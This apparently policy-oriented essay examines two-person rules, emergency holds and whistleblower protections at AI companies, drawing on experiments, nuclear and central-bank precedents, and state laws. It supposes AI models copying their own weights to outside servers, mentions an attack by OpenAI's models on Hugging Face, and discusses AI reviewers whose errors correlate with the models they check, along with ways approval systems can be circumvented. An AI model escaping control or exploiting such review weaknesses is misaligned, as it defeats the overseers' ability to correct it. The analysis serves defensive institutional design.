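Software can also enforce the independence that busy nurses rarely achieve. Pedersen describes ISE-T ("I See Everything Twice"), an experimental system by Potter, Bellovin and Nieh. Two administrators each make the same change to separate copies of a computer system, and the software applies it only if the results match. When the researchers asked users to create a secret way into the system, everyone did it differently, so the software detected every attempt. ISE-T doubles the work, and two administrators who agreed on a method beforehand could still get a malicious change applied.

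### Can two people resist a bribe better than one?

Anti-corruption bodies often recommend the "four-eyes principle", which requires at least two people to handle a decision. Schikora (2011), in *Bringing the Four-Eyes-Principle to the Lab*, tested it on 192 participants in Munich. One player could send an official a bribe of up to 12 units of play money, which the experimenter tripled. An official who accepted could then do the briber a favour worth 16 units, which cost the official 4 and the public 24. Other participants or the charity Doctors Without Borders stood in for the public.

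Some groups had one official, while others had two who had to agree. If the two disagreed twice, they could exchange messages for a minute. If they still disagreed, the honest choice prevailed, so either official could block a corrupt deal.

Bribery deals succeeded 25% of the time with one official. With two, they succeeded 47% of the time when each received the full bribe and 42% when they split it. If two officials had each independently accepted 25% of deals, both would have accepted only about 6%. The officials' messages suggest that the veto failed because pairs were better at working out that cooperating with the briber would be profitable over the ten rounds, and this reasoning tended to displace concern for the public.

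In China and Germany, Bühren, Li and colleagues (2015), in *Group Decision Making in a Corruption Experiment*, also found more corruption in groups than among individuals, on both sides of the deal. The replication data from Li, Bühren and Frank (2015) cover 504 students. Other results are less discouraging. Bodenschatz and Irlenbusch (2019), in *Do two bribe less than one?*, applied the four-eyes principle to the people offering bribes. The rule made no difference in a single round but reduced bribes when the game was repeated. In another laboratory game, adding a second official reduced corruption by making bribers less certain of success, but a go-between who knew the lowest bribe an official would take removed this benefit.

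These games leave out one of the main reasons to expect a two-person rule to work, which is that someone planning to steal a model has to reveal the plan to a colleague, who may report it. In Schikora's game the officials could not report each other, and the same players stayed together for all ten rounds. The results are therefore weak evidence about theft at an AI company, where the second person might call the police. They are better evidence about a long-standing pair who both gain from bending a rule, such as two managers whose bonuses depend on a release date. Changing the pairs regularly gives partners less time to start bending rules together. Pedersen cites a similar recommendation from the International Atomic Energy Agency that members of two-person teams swap with each other to avoid complacency.

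### When more guards mean less security

If five people each miss a mistake one time in ten, and their errors are independent, all five will miss it only once in 100,000 times. Anderson contrasts this calculation with a 2007 incident in which crews at Minot Air Force Base in North Dakota mistakenly loaded six live nuclear warheads onto a bomber. Storage handlers worked from an outdated schedule. The ground crew did not wait for an inspection and then failed to look through the missiles' inspection windows. A control centre did not check the identification numbers that a driver called in, and the navigator did not look at the wing carrying the live missiles. The warheads were missing for 36 hours. The five checks were not independent, because the airmen had replaced the official procedure with an informal checklist.

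Three years earlier, the political scientist Scott Sagan had argued in *The Problem of Redundancy Problem* (2004) that adding guards to a nuclear site can make it less secure. Guards may leave the work to one another, and managers who feel safer may take greater risks. Each new guard is also a new insider who could be a thief. In 1984, two of Indian prime minister Indira Gandhi's bodyguards assassinated her.

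Sagan's last point is strongest where each guard can do harm alone. In the earlier example, 200 employees had access to a system, each with a one-in-a-thousand chance of being hostile, and there was an 18% chance that the group included a saboteur. If sabotage takes two people, the chance that the group includes at least two saboteurs is only 1.7%, and they would also have to find each other. But if the company doubles the number of people with access to 400, perhaps to make a second approver easier to find, that chance rises to 6.1%. A two-person rule therefore works best with a small pool of approvers, just large enough to cover nights and holidays.

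Even a higher threshold fails if one organisation controls too many of the keys. In March 2022, thieves whom the FBI linked to North Korea took cryptocurrency worth about $620 million from Ronin, a network built for the online game Axie Infinity. Withdrawals needed signatures from five of nine keys. Sky Mavis, the company behind the game, controlled four of them. A separate organisation held a fifth but had let Sky Mavis sign on its behalf, and nobody withdrew that permission when it was no longer needed. Breaking into Sky Mavis's systems was therefore enough to obtain all five signatures.

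A threshold of five out of nine can withstand a bloc of four but not five, so the forgotten permission gave a sound design a single point of failure. Sky Mavis responded by raising the threshold to eight, which made theft harder but meant that losing any two keys would stop withdrawals. Distributing the keys among more organisations addresses the cause more directly, provided someone regularly checks who can actually use each key.

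### Grok's instructions and the keys to model weights

xAI had trouble with unauthorised changes to Grok's instructions twice in 2025. In February, users discovered that the chatbot's instructions told it to ignore sources that accused Elon Musk or Donald Trump of spreading misinformation. Igor Babuschkin, one of xAI's co-founders, said that an employee had made the change without approval, and the company reversed it. The "white genocide" incident, in which an employee bypassed the company's review process, followed three months later.

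After the May incident, xAI announced further checks so that employees could not change the instructions without review. It also promised to publish the instructions and have a team monitor Grok's answers around the clock. If the new checks work as xAI described, they block unreviewed changes that a written rule only prohibited. Publication and monitoring help people notice a bad change after it goes live.

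In July 2025 Grok praised Hitler in posts on X. This time xAI blamed an update to surrounding code rather than an unauthorised edit. The update had left outdated instructions in use for 16 hours. A review rule for the main instructions offers little protection if other code can alter them, or if a reviewer approves a harmful update.

Model weights need stronger protection because a leak is permanent. OpenAI wrote in *Securing Research Infrastructure for Advanced AI* (2024) that it required approval from several people for access to sensitive resources, including weights. When Anthropic activated its stricter ASL-3 protections in May 2025, it listed two-party authorisation for access to weights among more than 100 security controls. It also limited how fast data could leave the systems that stored the weights. Because a large model's weights take up so much space, this limit gives staff time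 to notice a theft, even if two people have conspired to approve it.

Neither measure guarantees that Anthropic could stop a determined insider. The version of its safety policy published that month excluded sophisticated insiders from the threats that the ASL-3 standard had to withstand. An employee with wide access and plenty of time may find a route that never triggers a request for approval.

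Two-person rules are hard to apply to model weights partly because software has to load the weights constantly to train a model or answer users' questions, and no human approves each load. If a company requires two people to approve direct access but lets one engineer change that software, the engineer can still reach the weights alone. The system that records approvals needs the same protection. Anyone who can edit the list of approvers without a second person's approval can add an accomplice or create a second account, and so arrange both approvals. Outsiders assessing a company's two-person rule should therefore ask who can change the rule, who can grant exceptions and how often they do so.

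### Can an AI system be the second person?

An AI reviewer is available at any hour and can examine every change without getting tired, which would remove much of the delay that makes two-person rules unpopular. Whether it should count as one of the two approvers depends on whether it judges independently of the person or system proposing the change.

An AI reviewer has no job to lose, so nobody can pressure it the way a manager can pressure a junior engineer, but somebody controls its instructions. If the engineer who proposes a change can also rewrite those instructions, or resubmit the change until the reviewer happens to approve it, that engineer controls both approvals. The Grok incidents show that this is a practical concern. An AI reviewer's vote should therefore not be counted as independent of anyone who can alter the reviewer.

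A different problem arises when one AI system reviews another's work, because both may make the same mistakes. Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared more than 350 models. On one set of test questions, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. Two models guessing at random among the three wrong answers to a four-option question would agree a third of the time. Models from the same developer or with the same architecture had more errors in common. Larger, more accurate models also tended to make the same mistakes, even when different companies had built them.

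Goel and colleagues (2025) reached a similar conclusion in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*. They found that models used as judges gave higher scores to models whose mistakes resembled their own, and that models' mistakes were becoming more alike as the models improved. Both studies give a reason not to assume that a more capable reviewer is more independent. They used test questions and models from 2025 or earlier, so their figures do not show how often a current model would miss a dangerous change to a live system.

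Shared errors can greatly weaken a review. Suppose an AI system leaves a serious flaw in 5% of the changes it writes. If a reviewer catches four out of five of those flaws, 1% of all changes will get through with a serious flaw. If the reviewer is a similar model and catches only two out of five, 3% will. A company might not notice this difference if it tested the reviewer only on flaws that humans wrote.

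An institution could test an AI reviewer by planting flaws, as the researchers did with the nurses. The test should include mistakes that the AI author makes, and compare the AI reviewer with an experienced human working under normal time pressure. A model from another developer, run by a separate team, is more likely to pass than a second copy of the author, though the results from Kim and colleagues suggest that changing developers will not remove all the shared errors. For irreversible steps, such as releasing weights, it is safer to keep two human approvers and let the AI reviewer pause the process until the humans have examined its objection.

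## When should one person be allowed to act first?

Some dangers require action before a second person can approve it. An engineer who notices a model copying its own weights to an outside server in the middle of the night should be able to disconnect it without waiting for a committee's approval. Many institutions therefore grant emergency powers, which let someone act faster or with fewer approvals than usual under conditions set in advance.

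An engineer using an emergency power may type the same command as one going rogue. The rogue engineer decides alone how much authority the situation calls for, while the engineer using an emergency power relies on authority that others granted beforehand, takes a step they can undo, and has to answer to them afterwards.

Some legal scholars would rather keep emergency powers out of the law. Oren Gross and Mark Tushnet have suggested that officials in an extreme crisis should openly break the law, then face legal liability unless their fellow citizens approve what they did. This would keep emergency measures from becoming precedents that outlast the emergency. Ackerman objects in *The Emergency Constitution* (2004) that officials who treat lawbreaking as a virtue may stir up more panic so that they can keep ruling outside the law. A company that expects engineers to break its rules in an emergency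 has a similar problem on a smaller scale. Conscientious engineers may hesitate when the emergency is real, and a saboteur can use the company's expectation as an excuse.

### The Roman dictatorship

In a crisis, the Senate of the Roman Republic could ask the consuls, Rome's two chief executives, to appoint a dictator with vast military and police powers. The consuls either chose him together or drew lots to decide which of them would choose. A consul could not appoint himself, so both had good reason to resist the request unless they thought the crisis was real.

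A Roman dictator served at most six months, and nobody could renew the term. He could not start an offensive war or judge civil cases, and he depended on the Senate for money. According to Ackerman, who draws on the historian Clinton Rossiter, Rome had about ninety dictators in three hundred years and none overstayed. That record covers only the original office. In the first century BC, Sulla and Julius Caesar revived the title without the six-month limit, and both had armies that the Senate could not resist.

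Ackerman doubts that a modern country could copy the Romans, because it would be odd to replace an experienced leader with a temporary one at the height of a crisis. But an AI company can borrow the Roman rule against appointing oneself. If a chief executive could gain the power to skip safety tests by declaring an emergency, the same person would judge the need and enjoy the benefit. It would be safer to leave the declaration to someone who gains nothing from it.

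### Ackerman's rising majorities

Writing after the terrorist attacks of 11 September 2001, the Yale law professor Ackerman feared that each new attack would produce repressive laws that long outlasted the panic. He proposed letting a president or prime minister use emergency powers alone for one week if the legislature was in session, and for at most two weeks if it was not, which would give legislators just enough time to meet.

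The powers would then lapse unless a majority approved them for another two or three months. A further two months would require 60% of the votes, the two months after that 70%, and every later renewal 80%. Ackerman expects that few legislatures would sustain an 80% majority for long, so the emergency would end by itself unless attacks continued. He also thinks leaders would use their powers more gently if they knew they would soon need their opponents' votes.

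A time limit restricts emergency powers much less if the same simple majority can keep extending it. Ackerman notes that an Israeli state of emergency lasts no more than a year, but parliament can renew it indefinitely by simple majority. When he wrote, the country had been in an official state of emergency since its creation.

Ackerman's scheme is only a proposal. He called it a "nonstarter" as an amendment to the US Constitution, though he thought Congress could enact much of it as ordinary law. The scheme also depends on normal conditions being safe to return to. That is a reasonable assumption for civil liberties, but if an AI model is still dangerous when a halt expires, returning to normal means restarting a dangerous model.

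### Emergency lending by the Federal Reserve

The Federal Reserve, America's central bank, needs more votes to use one of its emergency powers than to make ordinary decisions. Section 13(3) of the Federal Reserve Act lets it lend beyond its usual borrowers in "unusual and exigent circumstances", but only if at least five members of its Board of Governors vote in favour. The board has seven seats, so when two are empty, all five remaining governors must agree.

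After the financial crisis of 2008, Congress narrowed the power. The Secretary of the Treasury must now approve each lending programme beforehand. A programme must be open to a broad group of borrowers and cannot be set up to save one company from bankruptcy. Insolvent companies may not borrow, and others must show that they cannot get enough credit elsewhere. Within seven days of authorising help, the board must send two committees of Congress its justification, the recipients' names and the main terms, and it must update them every 30 days while any loan is outstanding.

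The high threshold makes sense because the power lets the central bank do something it is normally not allowed to do, and taxpayers could bear the losses. A power that only stops something for a few days can reasonably require fewer votes.

Extra approvals can also make an emergency power useless. In November 2015 the House of Representatives passed a bill, which did not become law, that would have required at least nine of the 12 presidents of the Federal Reserve's regional banks to approve emergency lending. Janet Yellen, then the Fed's chair, objected that the bill would "essentially repeal the Federal Reserve's remaining ability to act in a crisis" (Congressional Research Service, *Federal Reserve*, 2015).

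### A reactor operator who departs from the licence

Until 1983, American nuclear plants had no legal way to depart from their operating licences, even to prevent an accident. The 1979 accident at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania exposed the problem. During the emergency, operators needed to isolate certain tanks to keep nitrogen out of the reactor core while the cooling system was still under substantial pressure. Nobody had foreseen this need during licensing, and the plant's technical specifications prohibited isolating the tanks. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) cited this example in 1982 when it proposed an emergency exception, and added that plant operators were understandably reluctant to act against their licences.

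The exception is now in paragraphs (x) and (y) of the NRC's regulation 50.54. A plant may take reasonable action that departs from its licence if the action is "immediately needed to protect the public health and safety" and no permitted action offering equivalent protection is "immediately apparent". A licensed senior operator, at minimum, must approve the action first. The rules for a newer type of reactor licence include the same exception, as shown in *Facility licensee requirements* in the July 2026 version of the eCFR, the federal government's online edition of its regulations.

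eCFR's *Immediate notification requirements for operating nuclear power reactors* requires the plant to tell the NRC as soon as practical, and always within one hour. The plant must then report how well the measures are working and any plant behaviour it does not understand.

The NRC considered requiring its staff to approve each departure but decided against it. Approval would have shifted responsibility for safety from the plant to the regulator, and the NRC employees on site might not have been qualified to judge. The NRC said it would instead review each departure carefully afterwards and take enforcement action only if the plant had acted unreasonably in the circumstances. The exception does not apply when there is time to amend the licence in the usual way. The NRC admitted that its proposal gave plants little guidance on which emergencies would qualify.

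One commissioner, Victor Gilinsky, wanted a senior operator to make the decision, because he understood that ordinary operators had no training in the reasons behind the technical specifications. But someone of higher rank doesn't always know more. The NRC's draft *Clarified Requirements When Licensees Depart From a License Condition or Technical Specification* (2008) explains that the decision passes to more senior staff if they are available, and that these staff don't need an operator's licence or a senior operator's agreement.

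An AI company that copied this chain of command would let an executive with a release date to meet take the decision away from the engineer who understands the danger. The company could avoid this by letting either of them stop a model and allowing only a safety committee to overrule the stop.

### Do broader emergency powers work better?

In *Why Do Governments Call a State of Emergency?*, Bjørnskov and Voigt (2024) count at least 137 countries that had a state of emergency between 1985 and 2014. Governments tend to declare more emergencies where the constitution makes it easier to do so.

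Bjørnskov, Voigt and Khesali (2022), in *Unconstitutional States of Emergency*, classed 115 of 853 emergency declarations (13.5%) as unlawful. They counted an emergency as unlawful if the government declared it improperly, broke constitutional limits during it or kept it going too long. Autocracies broke the rules more often than democracies, and political turmoil led to more unlawful emergencies than natural disasters did. In an analysis of 97 emergencies with domestic causes, countries whose constitutions listed more grounds for an emergency were more likely to have unlawful ones.

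Data on natural disasters in 122 countries between 1990 and 2011 suggest that broader emergency powers do not save lives, a benefit that might have justified tolerating some abuse. The two economists' Index of Emergency Powers scores each constitution on six features. Three cover how easily a government can declare an emergency: who declares it, who must consent and which events justify it. The other three cover what the government gains, such as the power to dissolve parliament, suspend rights, seize property or censor the press.

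Disasters killed more people in countries whose constitutions gave governments more power, after allowing for the number of people affected, national income, population and type of government. The power to suspend basic rights accounted for much of this pattern. How easily a government could declare an emergency made no clear difference to deaths overall.

These are comparisons between countries, so other differences between governments could explain part of the result. The pattern also did not differ significantly between governments that had declared an emergency and those that had not, which is puzzling if using the powers caused deaths. The data are therefore better evidence that broad powers fail to help than that they cause deaths.

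*Covid and the Constitution* (Bjørnskov and Voigt, 2026) finds that more permissive emergency provisions were again associated with more unlawful behaviour during the pandemic. This time, democracies were substantially more likely than other countries to break the rules. Countries with a stronger rule of law were also more likely to do so. One possible reason is that independent courts expose violations that would go unnoticed elsewhere.

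Strict emergency rules can also lead governments to bypass them. Bjørnskov and Voigt (2022) found in *This Time is Different?* that many governments treated executive decrees as a substitute for a formal emergency, and that many used the pandemic as a pretext to restrict the media. Similarly, if an AI company's emergency procedure were too burdensome, engineers could find an informal way to switch off a model, and nobody would have to report or review the shutdown.

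A safety committee is very different from a national government, and no comparable data exist for AI companies. The findings apply most directly to emergency powers that let a leader do more than usual, such as releasing a model without the normal tests because a rival is about to release one. They are less relevant to a power that only lets someone stop a model briefly.

### Seven tests, applied to three actions

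These models and data suggest seven tests for letting one person act first. The institution should define the emergency in advance and allow only the steps that emergency requires. Others should be able to undo those steps. The power should expire after a fixed time unless people other than the one who used it vote to renew it. The person acting should tell the others at once, and someone independent should review the decision afterwards.

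None of the four models passes every test. A Roman dictator had the power of life and death, and the law sets no fixed end date for the Federal Reserve's loans. A reactor operator's emergency step may be impossible to undo, but so may the accident it is meant to prevent. Reversibility therefore has to be judged against what would happen if nobody acted.

| Test | Halting a release | Removing a leader | Deleting a model |
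|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger set in advance | Yes, such as a missing safety test | Difficult, except on narrow grounds | Yes, such as signs of an escape |
| Narrow scope | One model | The whole company | One model and the evidence in it |
| Reversibility | Yes, except for lost time | In part | Only if a copy survives |
| Automatic expiry | Yes | Only for a suspension | No |
| Renewal by others | Yes | Only for a suspension | No |
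| Immediate notice | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Later review | Yes | Yes | Harder without the model |

Halting a release comes closest to passing every test. The company can still release the model the following week, and the people who want it released will keep drawing attention to the halt.

Removing a leader is a poor case for letting one person act first, mainly because reinstating the leader does not restore the company to what it was. OpenAI's directors also did not face an emergency in the nuclear rule's sense, since Sutskever had been considering Altman's removal for at least a year. Their fear that Altman would find out was a reason for secrecy, but it did not prevent them from gathering evidence before removing him.

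A board that suspects its chief executive of leaking secrets could block their access to sensitive systems for a few days while it investigates. This is narrower than dismissal and expires automatically. It could still cause an uproar if it became public, so it should also require several directors' votes.

Deleting a model is the action least suited to one person's decision. Someone who fears that a model is escaping can disconnect the computers it runs on, which stops the copying as quickly as deleting it would. The company can then encrypt the weights and divide the key among several people, so that nobody can run the model alone. Deleting the company's own copy would not retrieve one that had already escaped, and it would destroy evidence that investigators need. One engineer could reasonably be allowed to delete a surplus copy on an exposed machine, as long as a secure copy remains elsewhere.

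### A 72-hour hold

A temporary hold is a stop that lapses after a fixed time unless others renew it. Suppose any member of a five-person safety committee can hold a release, or take a live model offline, for up to 72 hours. The member must send the other four a written reason within an hour. The hold ends after the 72 hours unless at least three of the five vote to renew it.

The 72 hours, like the one or two weeks in Ackerman's proposal, are meant to give everyone else time to meet. They cover a weekend, so a hold that begins on Friday evening doesn't expire before people return to work. If the committee can meet sooner, it should be able to end the hold sooner.

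The table uses the same committee as the earlier comparison of voting thresholds. It assumes that members make errors independently and do not change their minds during the 72 hours. A mistaken stop is worth −1 and a correct one +1.

| Rule | Mistaken stop begins | Mistaken stop continues after 72 hours | Rightful stop begins | Rightful stop continues after 72 hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any member can stop the model indefinitely | 57.8% | 57.8% | 99.99% | 99.99% |
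| Three must agree before any stop | 3.1% | 3.1% | 96.9% | 96.9% |
| Any member can hold for 72 hours, then three must renew | 57.8% | 3.1% | 99.99% | 96.9% |

The hold combines the speed of the first rule with the long-term accuracy of the second. If three votes are required first, a dangerous model keeps running until the committee has met, although this rule seems nearly as good at eventually stopping it. With the hold, a dangerous model almost always stops at once, and only 5.4% of mistaken holds last beyond 72 hours.

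Letting one member act first causes many short, needless stops. Suppose one in ten of the cases in which members consider a hold involves a real danger, and the committee would otherwise need 72 hours to meet. The hold is then worthwhile if leaving a dangerous model running for those three days does more than 5.2 times as much harm as a needless three-day stop. That seems likely for a model that is attacking other companies' computers, and less likely for one that sometimes gives rude answers.

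Members' views will probably change during the hold. If an investigation halves their typical error, the chance that they renew a mistaken hold falls from 3.1% to about 0.01%. But members may also assume there was a good reason for a hold that is already in place. If this raises everyone's estimate of the hold's value by 0.5, half the size of a typical error, the chance that a mistaken hold begins and is renewed rises to 15.7%. The committee can guard against this by requiring new evidence for renewal and never counting the hold itself as evidence.

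The two stages also limit what a hostile member can do. That member can always start a needless hold but will win its renewal only 12.1% of the time, as calculated earlier for a threshold of three. A hostile member who wants a dangerous model running again will also usually fail, because the other four will supply the three votes for renewal 87.9% of the time.

### When stopping does harm

A hold may harm people who depend on what it stops, even if everything can resume afterwards. The NRC's *Notices of Enforcement Discretion (NOEDs) for Operating Reactors and Gaseous Diffusion Plants* explains that following a licence to the letter can force a nuclear plant into an unnecessary shutdown or power cut without making anyone safer. In such cases the regulator can choose not to enforce the requirement.

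To limit disruption, a hold imposed by one person should be no broader than the danger requires. Holding back a new model usually leaves customers with the one they already have. Taking a live model offline is more disruptive, so the company could instead switch users to an earlier version or remove only the abilities that caused the alarm. It should also list in advance the hospitals, power companies and other users that cannot safely lose the service, and arrange a substitute for each.

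Some harm will remain. Ackerman proposes full compensation for innocent people whom the police detain in an emergency, partly as a matter of justice. An AI company could compensate customers for a hold that turns out to be mistaken. The company should pay rather than the member who imposed the hold, because otherwise members would be afraid to impose one when they should.

### Repeated holds

A member could block a release permanently by imposing a new hold whenever the last one expires. Blocking it for a year would take 122 holds, none of which would need a second vote. Written limits do not always prevent this kind of abuse in governments. According to Verfassungsblog, a website on constitutional law, some states have lived under an almost perpetual emergency despite their constitutional safeguards. Before the pandemic, by contrast, Mexico had declared only one emergency, in 1942.

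The committee's rules can allow each member only one hold on the same model for the same reason, so that one member can't prolong a delay by renewing the same hold. Five members acting in turn could still delay a release for 15 days. To prevent that, the rules could require two members to start any second hold unless someone has found new evidence.

Ackerman's rising majorities would be a stronger restraint, but they work poorly on a small committee. On a committee of five, a 60% majority takes three votes, while 70% and 80% both take four. A rightful hold gets at least four votes only 81.9% of the time, so nearly one dangerous model in five would go back into service at that stage. It would be safer to renew a hold once, for perhaps two weeks, and then require an ordinary decision on whether to fix the model, release it or withdraw it. A model that was already in service should stay offline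 until the committee decides.

### False alarms

If people see too many needless holds, they may stop taking holds seriously. On the earlier assumption that one occasion in ten involves a real danger, only 16% of holds are justified. Engineers who had seen about five needless holds for every justified one might be slow to obey the next, and the chief executive would have a good argument for abolishing the power.

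Renewal helps restore trust because 78% of the holds that three members renew are justified. Staff can treat the first 72 hours as a precaution and a renewed hold as a serious warning. The committee could also publish an internal record of its holds and how each one turned out, so that nobody has to rely on memory or rumour.

Another solution is to shorten the time one member can act alone. In the model, more than two-thirds of mistaken holds have only one supporter on the committee, compared with about 0.3% of justified ones. One member could therefore be allowed to stop an AI model for six hours, but need a second member's agreement to extend the hold to 72. If each of the other four has an 80% chance of answering the phone within an hour, the member will reach at least one of them 99.8% of the time. The share of full 72-hour holds that are justified would rise from 16% to 38%.

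This change would weaken the protection for a member who is right when everyone else is wrong. The 0.3% figure holds only if members make mistakes independently, and it is far too low for a committee whose other members share a blind spot or stand to gain from the release. A company that cannot appoint independent members should therefore keep the full 72 hours for each member.

The later review also affects how often people use the power. If the committee punished every mistaken hold, members would wait for certainty and act too late, but if it punished none, a hostile or careless member would have nothing to lose. The NRC penalises only unreasonable decisions, which is a sensible middle course provided that reviewers judge the member by what was known at the time. The chief executive may have wanted the release to go ahead, so someone else should appoint the reviewers.

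## When should a lone insider report, refuse or go public?

An insider whom colleagues have outvoted or ignored can object on the record, refuse to take part, report to a board or regulator, resign, or publish. Objecting and reporting leave the decision with others, but publishing permanently removes it from their control.

| Step | What it can correct | What it can damage | Can anyone undo it? |
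|---|---|---|---|
| Object on the record | Colleagues' ignorance of a danger | Working relationships | Yes |
| Refuse to take part | A step that needs this person | Work that others rely on | Usually, apart from lost time |
| Report to a board or regulator | A decision that someone higher up can change | Trust, and the time of investigators | Mostly |
| Resign | Little directly, though it may alert others | The insider's own access and vote | Only if the company agrees |
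| Publish | Secrecy itself | Security, and people wrongly accused | No |

The two OpenAI employees who e-mailed executives about weak monitoring put their objection on the record. The e-mail didn't slow the tests, but it later let reporters establish what the executives had known. An objection is most useful when it specifies the danger and the evidence that would show whether the danger is real, because colleagues can then check who was right.

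How much a refusal achieves depends on how replaceable the person is. One refusal stops an export of model weights that needs two approvals, but if ten engineers could do the same job, the manager will ask another. An engineer who refuses should do so openly. Secretly doing the work badly is closer to sabotage, because nobody gets the chance to answer the objection.

Resignation can help the side the insider opposes. Suppose a board of seven splits four to three over a risky release, and one of the three opponents resigns in protest. The four supporters now hold two-thirds of the filled seats, which may be enough to change rules they couldn't change before. People who leave may also lose the freedom to speak. Until May 2024, OpenAI's exit agreements threatened former staff who criticised the company with the loss of equity they had already earned. OpenAI dropped those terms after reporters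 exposed them.

Going public may be the only remedy when the people who would receive an internal report are hiding the danger. In June 2024, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind asked AI companies not to punish staff who go public after other routes have failed. An insider can limit the damage by leaving out dangerous details, for example by revealing that a company skipped a test of whether its model would help someone make biological weapons, but not what help the model would give.

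### How a protected channel changes the choice

Suppose five employees know a secret that would do more harm than good if published. If each is mistaken as often as each of the five committee members in the earlier examples, there is a 57.8% chance that at least one will publish it. This is an example of the unilateralist's curse.

If the five instead take the secret to an independent reviewer, who decides whether the public should know and errs as often as each of them does, the harmful publication goes ahead only 9.2% of the time. When publication would be right, at least one of the five almost always reports, and the reviewer approves publication 84.1% of the time. Letting a second reviewer, such as a regulator, approve what the first has rejected raises that figure to 97.5%, but also raises the chance of harmful publication to 16.9%.

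The benefit disappears if employees don't trust the channel. Someone who expects the reviewer to pass their name to management will either keep quiet or go straight to a journalist.

A good reporting channel also helps outsiders judge an employee who goes public, because without one a reckless leaker looks much like a conscientious one. If the company offered a safe way to report and the employee ignored it, the employee needs a strong excuse, such as a danger that could not wait. If the employee reported twice and heard nothing for months, the company has more to explain.

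### What the law protected in December 2026

California's SB 53 has been in force since January 2026. According to *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53*, an analysis by the legal research group LawAI, the law protects any employee who reports a violation of it, including a company's failure to follow its own published safety framework. Only "covered employees", whose jobs include assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents, are protected when they report a catastrophic risk and nobody has broken the law. It is unclear whether "covered employees" means a small safety team or also everyone who works on information security.

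The danger must be a catastrophic risk, meaning a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to death or serious injury for more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve the model helping with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, committing certain crimes without meaningful human oversight, or evading control. LawAI points out that a cyberattack does not count, however large, if a human directs the model to carry it out.

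Employees can take these concerns to the state attorney general, a federal authority, a manager with authority over them, or a colleague authorized to investigate. The list does not include journalists. Companies cannot adopt or enforce contracts that prevent such reports, according to Greenberg Traurig's *California Expands Whistleblower Retaliation Protections for Employees in the AI Sector* (2025).

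Large developers must also run an anonymous internal channel. According to Tech Policy Press' *California’s New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections*, the company must send the whistleblower monthly updates and share reports and responses with its officers and directors at least quarterly. It does not have to share a report with an officer or director accused in it. The rule gives directors a source of information that the chief executive does not control, which OpenAI's board lacked in 2023. However, most of Sutskever's complaints about Altman's honesty would probably not have qualified, because they did not concern a catastrophic risk.

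The law protects only employees, which leaves a serious gap for oversight institutions. Outside directors and trustees are normally not employees, and neither are the contractors that AI companies often hire to test models for dangerous behaviour. An earlier version of the bill covered contractors, but amendments removed them, according to a California State Assembly analysis.

The state's fine for retaliation is also small, at up to $10,000, compared with up to $1 million for other violations of SB 53. A lawsuit may deter companies more. Once an employee shows that reporting probably contributed to the punishment, the employer has to prove that it would have taken the same action anyway. An employee who wins can recover damages and legal fees.

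The other laws differ in whom they protect and how soon companies must report incidents themselves.

| Law | Status in December 2026 | Protection for insiders | Deadline for the company to report |
|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | In force | Employees, with limits on who may report lawful dangers | 15 days, or 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent |
| New York RAISE Act | Starts 1 January 2027 | Mainly the state's general whistleblower law | 72 hours |
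| Illinois SB 315 | Starts 1 January 2027 | Employees who raise AI safety concerns | 72 hours |
| EU AI Act | Partly in force | Employees, contractors, directors and others who report violations | Without undue delay, for the most capable general-purpose models |

Lawmakers left the whistleblower protections in earlier drafts out of New York's RAISE Act, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*, which was written before the governor signed the final amendment in March 2026. But LawAI notes that New York's general whistleblower law already covers contractors, as well as dangers to public health and safety that could seriously harm even one person. A New York contractor may therefore have better protection than a Californian one. The RAISE Act also lets any member of the public report a critical safety incident to a new state office,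 according to IRMI, but gives nobody a private right to sue under it.

In Illinois, the whistleblower rules take effect a year before the duty to hire independent auditors, as Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) explains. Only the state attorney general can enforce the law, with penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI*.

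Congress has considered a national rule, the AI Whistleblower Protection Act, which Senator Chuck Grassley introduced in May 2025. As introduced, the bill would cover contractors as well as employees. It would also protect reports of substantial and specific dangers to public safety, without California's threshold of 50 casualties.

The EU AI Act relies on a 2019 directive that protects whistleblowers in many industries and has covered violations of the Act since August 2026. Unlike SB 53, the directive sets out when someone may go public. People who have reported to the authorities may go public if no appropriate action follows within a fixed time, normally three months. Whistleblowers may go public at once if they have reasonable grounds to believe that the danger to the public is imminent or obvious, or that the authorities would ignore their report or expose them to retaliation.

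These conditions are also a sensible test for insiders outside Europe, although they offer no legal protection there. Under them, publication is a last resort, but someone who sees an immediate danger does not have to wait three months for a reply.

### What happens to people who report

Organisations confirm many of the reports they investigate. NAVEX, which runs reporting hotlines, analysed 2023 data from nearly 3,800 organisations and found that the median organisation substantiated 45% of the reports it investigated. An organisation can confirm a report and still do little about it, so the share that led to real change may be lower.

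Retaliation is common, but estimates depend heavily on whom researchers study. In a 2010 Merit Systems Protection Board survey of about 42,000 US federal employees, roughly a third of those identified as the source of a report said they had suffered reprisals or threats. *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?* (Dyck, Morse and Zingales, 2010) examined 216 alleged frauds at large American companies between 1996 and 2004. In 82% of the cases with a named employee whistleblower, that person reportedly lost their job, quit under pressure or had their duties significantly changed. The second figure comes from major public scandals, so it is weak evidence about what happens to someone who quietly reports a missing safety test. Nobody has published comparable data on AI companies.

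A dispute at OpenAI shows how hard it can be to judge an individual case. Around the start of October 2026, the company dismissed three members of its safety team, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. Korbak and Balesni had helped investigate an attack by OpenAI's models on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Korbak was also the technical contact for METR, a non-profit that OpenAI had asked to audit the incident.

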